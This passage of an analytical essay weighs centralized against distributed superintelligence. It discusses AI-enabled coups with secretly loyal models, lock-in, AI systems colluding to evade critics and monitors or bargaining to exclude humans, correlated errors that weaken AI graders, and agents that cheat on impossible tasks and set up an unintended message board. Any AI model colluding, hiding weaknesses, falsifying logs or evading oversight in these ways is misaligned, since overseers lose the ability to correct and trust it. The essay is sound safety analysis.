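Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation has limits. A system that fails unnoticed may learn something that helps it next time, and many systems acting at once could succeed before the developer can react. The policy also requires someone who can switch everything off. A company can withdraw its own models but not a rival's, and nobody can withdraw open weights. Ten independent developers could still learn from one another's near misses, but only if they heard about them and chose to act. A single developer has an advantage here, provided it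 is willing to shut its systems down.

### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can also cause a weakest-link failure. Suppose ten developers have equally capable models and nine decide that publishing the weights would be too dangerous. If the tenth sincerely disagrees and publishes, the caution of the other nine makes no difference.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

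In their model, each of N actors estimates how much an action would help or harm the common good, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimate is the true value, V*, plus a random error. If the action is harmful, a given actor mistakes it for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(d) is the probability that the error is at most d. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for ten AI systems when one failure is enough.

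In the model, actors' errors in estimating an action's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the action's true value is −1, a single actor would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 82% with ten. The risk rises even though no actor is selfish or biased towards action, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and that actor's error is likely to be larger in a larger group.

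Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy:

- The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not produce agreement, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous to share.
- Each actor can demand a larger apparent benefit, much as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less than the item seems to be worth. If true values also follow a bell curve around zero, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.
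- The actors can let the group decide, by following existing laws and institutions or by holding a majority vote. Even a rule that the tallest member decides would remove the bias towards acting.

In the example, a majority of five can approve the harmful action only if at least three misjudge it, which has a probability of about 3%. The risk is 16% if one person decides and 58% if any of the five can act alone. This is a strong argument for sharing control over one project, but it doesn't justify having ten projects that can each act alone. The benefit of voting also depends on the voters judging independently, because five voters who all relied on the same AI adviser might all make the same mistake.

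Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem. If an action's true value is +1 and five members each have a veto, there is a 58% chance that at least one will mistakenly block it. Bostrom and colleagues point to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. An international AI body that needed every member's consent to shut down a dangerous system would have the same weakness.

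*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also concedes that history does not clearly favour more conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, adds the examples of the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and argues that social pressure already restrains people enough. But if Semmelweis had been wrong that doctors should wash their hands, his mistake would not have endangered humanity. The success of dissent in such cases is weak evidence about irreversible actions.

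Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the problem matters less when later checks can catch a mistake. A researcher can safely propose a doubtful drug because many later stages of testing exist to find its dangers. Society has no such protection against some rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he thought future AI would combine all three. If the evaluation gaps that Paskov and colleagues found are typical, open-weight models still lack anything like those drug trials.

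### Risk over time

A small yearly risk becomes a large one over enough years. The formula is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is now the number of years instead of systems. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 10% over a century, and one of 1% to 63%.

This can change which arrangement is safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that centralized superintelligence carries a 10% risk during its creation and 0.1% a year afterward, while distributed superintelligence carries no creation risk but 0.5% every year. Centralization is about twenty times as dangerous in the first year. The cumulative risks are equal after about 26 years, and after a century they are 19% for centralization and 39% for distribution.

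The labels could just as easily be reversed. Distribution might be most dangerous at first, before anyone has built defences, and fairly safe later. A single ruler of a superintelligence might behave well for decades and then hand over to a worse successor. Centralization would then look safer over the first 26 years but more dangerous over the century.

The yearly risk need not stay constant, and over very long periods a constant rate gives strange results. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that a yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000 leaves about one chance in 10⁴³ of surviving a million years. It argues that assuming such a rate basically amounts to assuming that no advanced civilization can last.

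The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *what is existential security*, thinks humanity should bring this century's risk down to a very low level and then keep reducing it. If the risk were 1% this century and halved every century afterwards, the total risk over all time would be just under 2%. If it stayed at 1% per century, the total would pass 60% within a hundred centuries. Over long periods, an arrangement's ability to find and correct its mistakes may therefore matter more than its initial risk.

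### The numbers nobody knows

The formulas do not determine the value of p, how strongly failures are correlated, or the chance that people could repair the damage. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk from AI as a whole, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The figure for any particular system is even less certain. The language models in the study mostly gave answers fairly close to 10%, but models that learned from similar text may share the same errors.

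The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how likely each system is to fail and how many failures it takes to cause one. If each of ten independent systems has a 1% chance of failing, the risk is about 10% when one failure is enough and almost zero when it takes five. If each has a 30% chance, the risk is about 97% when one failure is enough and 15% when it takes five.

The number of systems may also change p. Competition could leave each developer less time for testing, and newcomers may be less careful than those who started earlier. But ten developers might each build a weaker system than one developer with all the money and chips, and they could learn from one another's accidents. More outsiders might also look for flaws.

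If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, ten systems with a risk of about 1% each are as dangerous as a single system with a 10% risk. If it takes five independent failures, each system's risk could rise to about 27% before the ten became as dangerous as the single system. If five failures are still needed but half of each system's risk comes from a shared cause, that limit falls to just under 20%. A race that doubled every developer's risk from 10% to 20% would then cancel the whole advantage of having ten systems.

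## What a centralized superintelligence risks, and what it offers

A single superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe by escaping its makers' control. It could also cause one while obeying them, if they used it to seize power permanently. How much distributing AI could reduce existential risk depends on how likely these outcomes are and on what safety a centralized project could offer.

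The US government may already have the legal power to create such a project. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities that are essential to national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that the government could use the act to monopolize the computing power needed to train frontier models. AI companies would keep their current owners but could no longer train such models themselves. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and the government might need approval from Congress or the courts.

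### One attempt at alignment

Suppose one project builds a superintelligence and has no rival. Its developers train the system, test it and fix the faults they find while they can still switch it off, so the tests can't directly show what it would do once they could no longer do so. A system that behaves well only while people can correct it would pass these tests. Eventually the developers trust it with something important, such as military networks or the design of its successor. If they have misjudged it, they find out when no other system is strong enough to contain it.

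Experts can badly misjudge their own technology. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American thermonuclear test on Bikini Atoll. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout caused a disputed number of deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. After the explosion, the designers could correct their calculations before the next test, whereas a misjudged superintelligence would still be running and might resist correction.

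A careful monopolist would get more than one attempt, because it would build a series of weaker models first and learn from their faults. It could also use older models it trusts to watch newer ones, or have separate teams train systems by different methods. This would recover some of the variety that rival developers provide. But the teams would share managers, and probably many assumptions. If the managers dismissed a worrying test result, no outside developer would be running a similar test that might lead to a different conclusion.

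### Seizing power with an obedient AI

Coups usually depend on soldiers and officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could end that dependence and describes three ways a small group could take over a country.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with personally loyal AI systems and justify each replacement on grounds of efficiency. No one would need to plan a coup until most of the people who could block it had been replaced.

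Developers could also build secret loyalties into a model. It would appear to follow the law but act for a few people inside the company when it mattered. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, the model could pass this loyalty on to later versions. One of those could eventually run part of a government or an army that didn't know whom the model served.

The third route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials control the only AI that surpasses human experts in strategy, hacking and weapons design. The AI could do the work of an enormous staff in planning their takeover, while everyone who might oppose them would have much weaker tools.

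The safeguards that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose are aimed at each of these routes:

- developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, and let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties
- developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, and disclose what their systems can do
- armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier, and let no small group command enough of it to seize power

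A single national project would make some of these much harder, because the army would have only one supplier and few people outside the project would know enough to audit it. But distributing development wouldn't be enough to prevent a coup, because a president could buy AI from five competing companies and still carry one out if all five products obeyed the president without question.

A reader who discussed *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a human coup attempt can also make an AI takeover more likely. Anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power, and can't easily use other people to control those systems at the same time. If the systems are misaligned, the attempt gives them an excellent opportunity to take power themselves. So the two risks partly add up, even though humans and AI can't both end up in charge. A project run by reckless or power-hungry people is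 also more likely to lose control of its AI.

### Why a regime might never end

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that can no longer be changed. *What is lock-in?* reports that the physicist Jess Riedel connects it to Bostrom's singleton: if an AGI singleton's values do not change, they are locked in.

No human regime has been permanent. Leaders die and their successors want different things, officials reinterpret the founding principles, people rebel, and foreign powers invade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove almost all of these causes of change.

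Software does not age, so a regime could keep the same decision-maker indefinitely. The regime could store a detailed record of its values, or a whole AI mind that understood them, keep copies in many places, and use error correction to repair damaged data. If an official AI started to interpret the rules differently, the regime could compare it with an archived copy and restore the original. AI systems could also do the work of the police and army, so a rebellion would have no soldiers to win over.

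Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that such institutions could competently pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. To do so, an institution would have to be strong enough to defeat every outside threat. A centralized superintelligence would meet that condition from the start. Rival powers could also meet it by agreeing to set up a common institution and giving it enough force, so having several powers today doesn't rule out lock-in later.

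Their conclusion is only that lock-in would be possible, and a ruler might not want it. Many people would hesitate to fix their present opinions for a million years. But rulers have often tried to settle the succession for good with much weaker tools, and this technology would let them do it. A ruler also needs alignment to work in order to lock in chosen values, since otherwise the AI's aims may become permanent instead.

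One organization could come to rule the world without staging a coup. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that if AI starts improving itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could gradually become a de facto world government. The paper treats this as one possibility among several, since bottlenecks might slow progress and competitors might catch up. It is still a reason to want more than one government to lead the first project. The people who choose who runs that project could be deciding how the world is governed, even if they only mean to set up a research programme.

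### What one project could do better

A developer with close rivals may be overtaken if it stops for six months to investigate a fault, while a monopolist would only be delayed. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists this as a benefit of a monopoly, which could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment. The monopolist would still have to choose to spend the time on misalignment.

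Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined centralization in detail in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). By centralization they mean merging all Western AGI projects, in practice American ones, or closing all but the leader. Centralization would end racing between Western companies. But regulation could also restrain that racing, and competition gives companies some reason to expose one another's faults and publish safety research.

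The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power might give America a bigger lead, and so more time to pause near the dangerous stage. But China might pool its own resources in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the American project. Pausing a project founded to beat China might also be politically difficult, however large its lead.

John Wentworth, in the discussion that followed, thought the biggest effect of centralization would be to greatly slow AI progress. He gave the example of nuclear fusion, where many groups were trying different designs in the 1960s. One faction then won most of the government funding for large tokamaks, which are ring-shaped reactors, and progress became very slow. Another reader replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets, materials and electronics, so the difficulty of the problem may have caused the centralization.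 Davidson and Hadshar had mentioned bureaucracy as a disadvantage in the race with China, but if Wentworth is right, it might give alignment research more time. One of the pair answered that slowing everything down indiscriminately would also make the safety work less competent, which seems a fair objection to relying on bureaucracy for protection.

A central project also has fewer sites to secure. A reader of the essay supposed, with made-up numbers, that hackers have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. If there are three projects and the hackers divide their efforts, their chance against each might fall to 33%, but their chance of succeeding at least once would be about 70%. Each project would have to reduce its risk to about 21% to keep the overall risk at 50%.

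This assumes that the single project attracts no extra attention. Davidson and Hadshar expect that it would, because putting everything into one project would signal to China how important the US thinks AGI is. A big push could also create more people to bribe or deceive, since a national project might hire 1,000 staff, while three laboratories might have 300 between them. They also think the government could probably provide high-level security to between two and five projects. On balance they expect a single project's model to be harder to steal, but they don't know whether this would outweigh the stronger attempts to steal it.

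Perhaps the clearest advantage of centralization is the ability to stop. If a model shows early signs of deceiving its developers, a single project can halt and study the problem without persuading competitors to do the same. But everyone then depends on that project's judgment of the evidence.

Finally, a central authority could stop reckless developers elsewhere. One critic of the essay argued that the surest defences against misaligned AI are controlling who uses advanced computing hardware, destroying it, or banning advanced AI by treaty, and that all of these look a lot like centralization. Davidson replied that they need not mean a single project. A regulator can license several developers and shut down the dangerous ones without owning a superintelligence. This arrangement offers much of the safety benefit of central authority without the greatest concentration of power, but it may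 fail if a developer's AI becomes too capable for any regulator to restrain.

### The verdict, and the replies to it

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its abuses. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems and could keep them for itself while selling weaker ones at monopoly prices, so the rest of the world would fall behind. Because there is only one president to deal with, it would also become closely tied to the government, removing another independent centre of power.

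Laws could require the project to share access and limit what it does with its money. Davidson and Hadshar think such rules would be less reliable than competition, because companies with rivals must sell good products to survive, whereas a monopolist would share access only as long as the policy lasted.

They hold this view with little confidence, but are more confident that nobody should be sure centralization would be good. They also think that how well a project is run matters more than the number of projects. Their view depends on their estimate that the risk from misalignment is below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. To use invented numbers, suppose centralization cuts the chance of an AI takeover by a quarter but raises the chance of permanent dictatorship from 2% to 6%. If the chance of takeover starts at 8%, it falls to 6%, and the total risk rises from 10% to 12%.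 If it starts at 40%, it falls to 30%, and the total risk drops from 42% to 36%.

One reader objected that if AI takeover is likely, it hardly matters how power would be divided among humans who are about to lose it, and almost any human group in charge would be better than none. The authors replied that a single project might worsen the race with China and so make takeover more likely, and that some human dictatorships could be worse than extinction. The second claim is as much a moral judgment as a prediction, so people who agree about every probability could still disagree about it.

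The critic who favoured central control of computing hardware objected more fundamentally that each AGI project is like drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems. If attackers have the advantage over defenders, an aligned system built three months before a misaligned one won't help much. The critic concluded that humanity should draw as rarely as possible and use any aligned system it gets to improve the odds before drawing again.

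Davidson answered that one good project might also protect all the others by solving alignment and sharing the method, by proving that standard training produces dangerous AI, or by showing that safe development can be profitable. The critic put the chances that these would meaningfully change the risk at 75%, 30% and 20% respectively, and doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. If each project has a 40% chance of solving alignment, a single project leaves a 60% chance that nobody does. With five independent projects, the chance that nobody does falls to about 8%, but the chance that all five succeed is only 1%. Having five projects is therefore much better than having one if a single solution spreads to all of them, but much worse if each has to find its own.

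Davidson thought one good project could save the rest at the capability levels of the time and for a few years after, but that this might reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. He later became more worried about racing, and agreed with the critic that companies had released models that blatantly lied and that customers had used them anyway. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six. Even people who reject a monopoly because of the danger of tyranny may want only a few frontier developers, rather than AGI for everyone.

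### What history can show

Part of Naam's historical case is that plural societies have proved resilient and have done the most to advance their people's well-being and freedom. The record of twentieth-century dictatorships supports him, and may even understate the danger of a central superintelligence. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime, and Stalin's and Mao's worst policies ended or eased after they died, but AI might rule out relief through either foreign defeat or a ruler's death.

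But the free societies Naam admires centralize some kinds of power. Their citizens can publish, trade and vote, but the state controls the army and private citizens may not own nuclear weapons. Their history supports combining wide freedom with central control of the most destructive technology, and people disagree about whether superintelligence should be centrally controlled too. Rivalry between states also has a much worse record than pluralism within them. The First World War, for example, began among several powers of roughly similar strength.

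The Soviet Union is another common example. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay argued that a single AGI project would fail as the Soviet planned economy did, through poor allocation of resources, a lack of competition and inflexible plans. This is evidence that a monopoly may be inefficient, but it is weaker evidence about safety, since an inefficient project might build superintelligence later or badly.

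In a 2026 article in Mint, Kaushik Basu, an economist at Cornell and former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, pointed out that the only time anyone used atomic bombs in war was when the United States had a monopoly on them. Countries showed restraint after the Soviet Union and a few others had acquired them, and he suggested that the same logic may apply to AI. He concluded that the US should seek an agreement with China, but has no reason to develop AI at full speed if it fails to get one.

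The timing fits his argument only partly. The US dropped both bombs in August 1945, in the last days of a world war, and didn't use another in the four years before the Soviet test of August 1949 ended its monopoly. The war may explain the bombings better than the monopoly does. Fear of retaliation probably did restrain both sides later, but they came close to disaster in the Cuban missile crisis, and a single failure of deterrence could have killed more people than the two bombs did. Only nine states have nuclear weapons even now. At most, the case supports having a few cautious powers rather than one, not giving the weapon to everybody.

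An AI can also make its own decisions, which a nuclear bomb cannot. Nuclear deterrence works because each government can roughly predict what its own weapons will do and fears what the other side will do with theirs. A misaligned AI might not be deterred by the threat of retaliation against the country that built it, and its owners might not know its goals. We can therefore learn more from these historical cases about coups and lock-in than about alignment, because no earlier weapon could have misled the people testing it.

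### Telling a tolerable project from a dangerous one

If a government set up a central project, outsiders would need ways to judge it early enough to act on what they found. Independent auditors should be able to examine the models and how the project trained them, and to look for secret loyalties as well as misalignment. They need to be able to publish their findings or order a halt, and the project's director should not be able to fire the auditors.

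Authority inside the project should also be divided, so that no one person has the power to do all three of these things: change the AI's values, decide who may use it, and command the systems that enforce that decision. The discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's essay included a more ambitious division. One project would train the basic models and check them for catastrophic risks, and the law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five private companies would adapt and sell the models. The public would have competing suppliers, and the project would be barred from using its best AI to lobby or shape public opinion. The project would still have that AI on its own computers, so auditors would have to verify that the project was obeying the ban.

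A tolerable project would also publish the rules its AI follows, including whose orders it obeys and which orders it refuses. These refusals should apply even to the project's own leaders. For example, the AI might refuse to help anyone cancel an election or to train a successor with hidden instructions. With public rules, auditors can check the system's behavior against them, and staff can recognize an order that breaks them.

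The hardest requirement is a binding way to return power. A promise to share control when it becomes safe lets the people who would lose power decide when that is. It would be better for the project's authority to expire on a fixed date unless a legislature, or several governments, voted to renew it. The terms should also say who receives the models and computing power afterwards, because an emergency project could otherwise continue just because nobody had agreed on what should replace it.

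Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a central project from ignoring these checks once it had enormous power, and have seen no plan that comes close to a reliable answer. Written rules would do little unless other institutions controlled something the project needed, such as its chips, its electricity or part of the key to its models. That might work while the AI was still fairly weak, so the early years would provide the best evidence of whether the checks were real. Outsiders would have some reason to trust them if auditors delayed an important model and the project complied. If the overseers had never made the project delay or change anything, nobody could tell whether they had any real power.

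## Whether many AI systems would keep one another in check

A single project depends on human overseers to catch a misaligned system. If there are many projects, other AI systems could help catch one, as Altman, Naam and Zuckerberg all hope, but only if those systems oppose the misaligned system instead of joining it.

### Making collusion a bad bet

Eric Drexler, who wanted many limited services instead of one superintelligent agent, thinks people can get reliable answers from AI systems they don't trust. He argued this in *Reframing Superintelligence* and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

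Suppose engineers ask a superintelligent system to design the security of a power grid. If the system has aims of its own, it might hide a weakness it could use later. The engineers can't find such a weakness themselves, so they ask a second system to look for one. The usual objection is that the second system would find the weakness but not report it, because both systems would benefit.

Drexler's answer is to make silence too risky. The engineers would ask several systems for designs and several others for criticism, and would give the critics opposing objectives. A system that hid a weakness would have to count on the silence of every critic, although it couldn't talk to them freely and knew little about their training. He lists six conditions that affect whether collusion works:

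| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | a few have to take part | many have to take part |
| Informers | the plot can survive them | one informer ruins it |
| Similarity | the systems share histories and objectives | their histories differ and their objectives conflict |
| Communication | any two systems can exchange information | information flows through a few limited channels |
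| Repetition | they decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | each decides once and sees little |
| Shared knowledge | they all know these facts | they lack common knowledge of their situation |

Drexler expects people to choose the options in the right-hand column for ordinary practical reasons. Varied proposals and critics improve the answers. Developers can apply a fixed model to a series of problems without letting it remember earlier ones, which keeps its results stable and also stops it from building up trust with a partner. They can also leave general knowledge of the world out of a specialist model's training. That last suggestion now looks dated, because the leading models learn from much of the internet, probably including his writing on how to prevent collusion.

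He applies the same principle in what he calls an agency architecture. AI models compete to propose plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialized agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

Adding more systems helps only if a plot needs all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each system would independently join a plot 90% of the time and that one informer is enough to expose it. With five systems, all would join 59% of the time, but with twenty, all would join only 12% of the time. Now suppose that each system would join only 30% of the time, but that any five could do the damage by themselves. The chance that at least five join is 0.2% if there are five systems and 76% if there are twenty. A coup resembles the second case because it needs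 enough officers to succeed, but not all of them.

Drexler designs his teams of critics so that one honest critic can expose a bad plan. Nothing guarantees this in society at large, where a few hundred colluding systems among millions might be enough to carry out such a plan.

### A deal that leaves people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects such checks to fail once the systems are intelligent enough. He thinks that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, they would naturally cooperate with one another and not with people.

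Human conspirators find it hard to trust each other, because any of them can promise silence and then betray the others, and no court will enforce the agreement. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could avoid this problem by reasoning about one another's code to work out what each would do, rather than relying on promises. People couldn't join such a bargain, because they can't understand a superintelligence's code well enough to check its promises, and they can't offer comparable proof that they would keep their own.

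AI systems with different goals could still make the deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two AI systems each control 30% of the world's resources and people control the remaining 40%. If the two can safely take the human share and split it evenly, each ends up with 50%. One might want to build telescopes and the other to prove theorems, but both would prefer 50% to 30%.

Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree partly about what the systems would want. Drexler envisions limited services that would have no use for half the world, whereas Yudkowsky assumes almost all superintelligences would have long-term goals and so a reason to bargain. But Drexler also asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI, so he doesn't rely entirely on the systems being harmless.

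The deeper disagreement is about whether the systems could come to trust one another. In the example above, a plot among twenty systems had a 12% chance because each had to rely on nineteen others without knowing their intentions. If they could verify those intentions, most of that uncertainty would disappear, and a group with no informers could proceed with confidence. Drexler would limit what the systems can learn about each other by restricting their communication. Yudkowsky doubts that people could outwit a group of minds far more capable than their own. No one has tested either view directly, and evidence from weaker systems can only partly settle the disagreement.

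Both could be right, since Drexler claims that people can arrange AI systems so that collusion fails, and collusion could still be common where nobody has done so. A careful operator can decide which systems talk to each other and what each one remembers, but nobody can do that for all the AI agents in a society. Although rival developers would be better than a single developer at supplying systems with different histories, Drexler's argument supports using many AI systems more than it supports spreading control over them.

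### Do different models make different mistakes?

Even an honest AI system will miss another system's errors if both have the same blind spot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's public leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's.

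Each question on Stanford's leaderboard had three wrong answers, so when two models both answered wrongly, random choice would have led them to the same answer a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong answers, random choice would give about 13% agreement, and the average was 42%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because exam writers try to make the wrong answers tempting, so two human candidates would also agree more often than chance.

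More worryingly, accurate models agreed more. On Stanford's leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often when both were wrong. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, while a shared company added nearly 7 and a shared architecture nearly 8. So choosing a checker from a different company helps somewhat, but the checker is still far from independent.

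Using AI systems to check one another may sometimes not help at all, because different systems can make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Comparing their answers would have revealed almost none of the errors on those questions.

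The team then used some models to grade others. A grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it couldn't recognize correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A weak AI monitoring a stronger one could therefore miss faults and flag good work as faulty.

In a simulation of hiring, applicants rejected by one firm had far fewer second chances than the number of firms suggested, because the language models judging them tended to agree. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all the agreement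 was error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined AI graders more closely. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match 82% of the time by chance. An existing measure takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could be:

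similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models' results matched 91% of the time, their similarity would be 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to reflect how confident each model was.

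Nine models then graded open-ended answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers, roughly as an AI overseer would. The graders favored models that resembled them. One grader from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Across all the graders, the correlation between a model's similarity to the grader and the grade it received averaged 0.84. Part of this is because better models tend to resemble good graders, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

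Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different measure. If this continues, AI systems will become worse at catching one another's errors as people come to depend on them more.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested fifteen models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

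This result counts against voting but is fairly good for Drexler's design, in which a critic only has to show people the flaw and doesn't have to outvote the others. At least one member of the group nearly always had the right answer. The design should work when a flaw is easy to confirm once pointed out, such as a bug that crashes a program. It would work less well if people had to choose between two confident experts on a subject they didn't understand. A group may also have no member that can object. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 problems and found 160 problems that every model got wrong, sometimes with the same wrong answer.

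None of these studies measures whether models would help a misaligned system. Two models could make identical mistakes about Colombian law and still differ completely in whether they would help, or make different mistakes and respond to such a system in the same way. Models that learned from similar data by similar methods may also have acquired similar aims along with similar errors. The studies do show that models are not independent just because different companies sell them.

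### A general intelligence that nobody notices

Drexler's critics know which plan to examine, but Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a case in which nobody knows where to look. Their paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that has general intelligence as a group although no single agent has it.

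Their example is a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results. The group can produce an analysis that none of its members could have produced alone. If agents combined their skills like this across enough kinds of work, they would amount to a general intelligence that no company had set out to build.

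Tomašev and colleagues think economic incentives favor this outcome. The best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialized models and software that sends each job to the right one. Common communication standards let agents from different makers find and use one another. The network might improve gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better system for assigning work. It might even hire people for physical or specialist tasks while setting the goals itself.

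Safety tests could miss all this, because developers mostly test one model at a time and each model in the network might pass. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that overseers monitor the network instead, tracking which problems groups of agents can solve that no single member can, and how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities. Overseers would also look for a stable, closely connected cluster of agents that was turning into an "intelligence core" (the paper's term).

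The patchwork is still a hypothesis. The argument for it rested partly on large gaps in individual models' abilities, and a patchwork is less likely to arrive first if developers keep filling those gaps. Naam's finding that extra copies mostly add speed is also some evidence against it, though agents with different skills can help one another more than copies can.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards:

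- **Market design.** Agents trade inside a controlled environment, with people or software checking what goes in and out. Each agent has an identity tied to a legal owner, and some must put down a deposit that they lose if they misbehave. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop activity when it looks dangerous.
- **Safety of each agent.** Before an agent enters the market, it has to meet standards for alignment, resistance to manipulation and obedience to a shutdown order.
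- **Monitoring.** Independent human overseers and automated tools watch for collusion and sudden jumps in ability, test the market's defences, and trace the causes of accidents.
- **Regulation.** Governments, insurers and standards bodies assign liability, charge more for risky agents, and prevent any group of agents from accumulating too much power or computing capacity.

According to the paper, these layers will probably be robust enough only if their failures are "largely uncorrelated". Extra layers add little protection if one fault can defeat them all, as with the ten AI systems that shared a flaw.

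The layers as described depend on many of the same things. AI judges would decide whether agents had fulfilled their contracts, and AI tools would help people monitor exchanges too fast for them to follow. If the judges, the monitors and the agents all came from a few similar models, Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the judges would be too lenient toward errors they shared with the agents. Most of the layers also rely on accurate logs, so an agent that could falsify its log might deceive the monitors, the insurer and the court at once.

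Tomašev and colleagues recognize several of these problems. They want independent bodies to supply the AI judges, and would keep some alarm thresholds secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. They also cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating directly. Drexler relies on restricting messages, which would not stop that kind of coordination.

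A patchwork also gets its abilities from communication, so the market rewards the connections Drexler would cut. Tomašev and colleagues still think a network may be easier to govern than one AGI, because regulators can watch what agents send each other but can't easily see what happens inside a single system. They accept that this oversight requires some central enforcement, which powerful people or the patchwork itself might capture. It also requires agents to use the channels that regulators are watching.

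### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents found a channel that OpenAI had not intended them to have. The best account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organization that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident.

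On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills, intending to keep them isolated from one another. By mistake, the test gave some of them impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, agents noticed signs of others working in parallel, and one of them set up a message board. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. About 1,200 eventually used it, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files.

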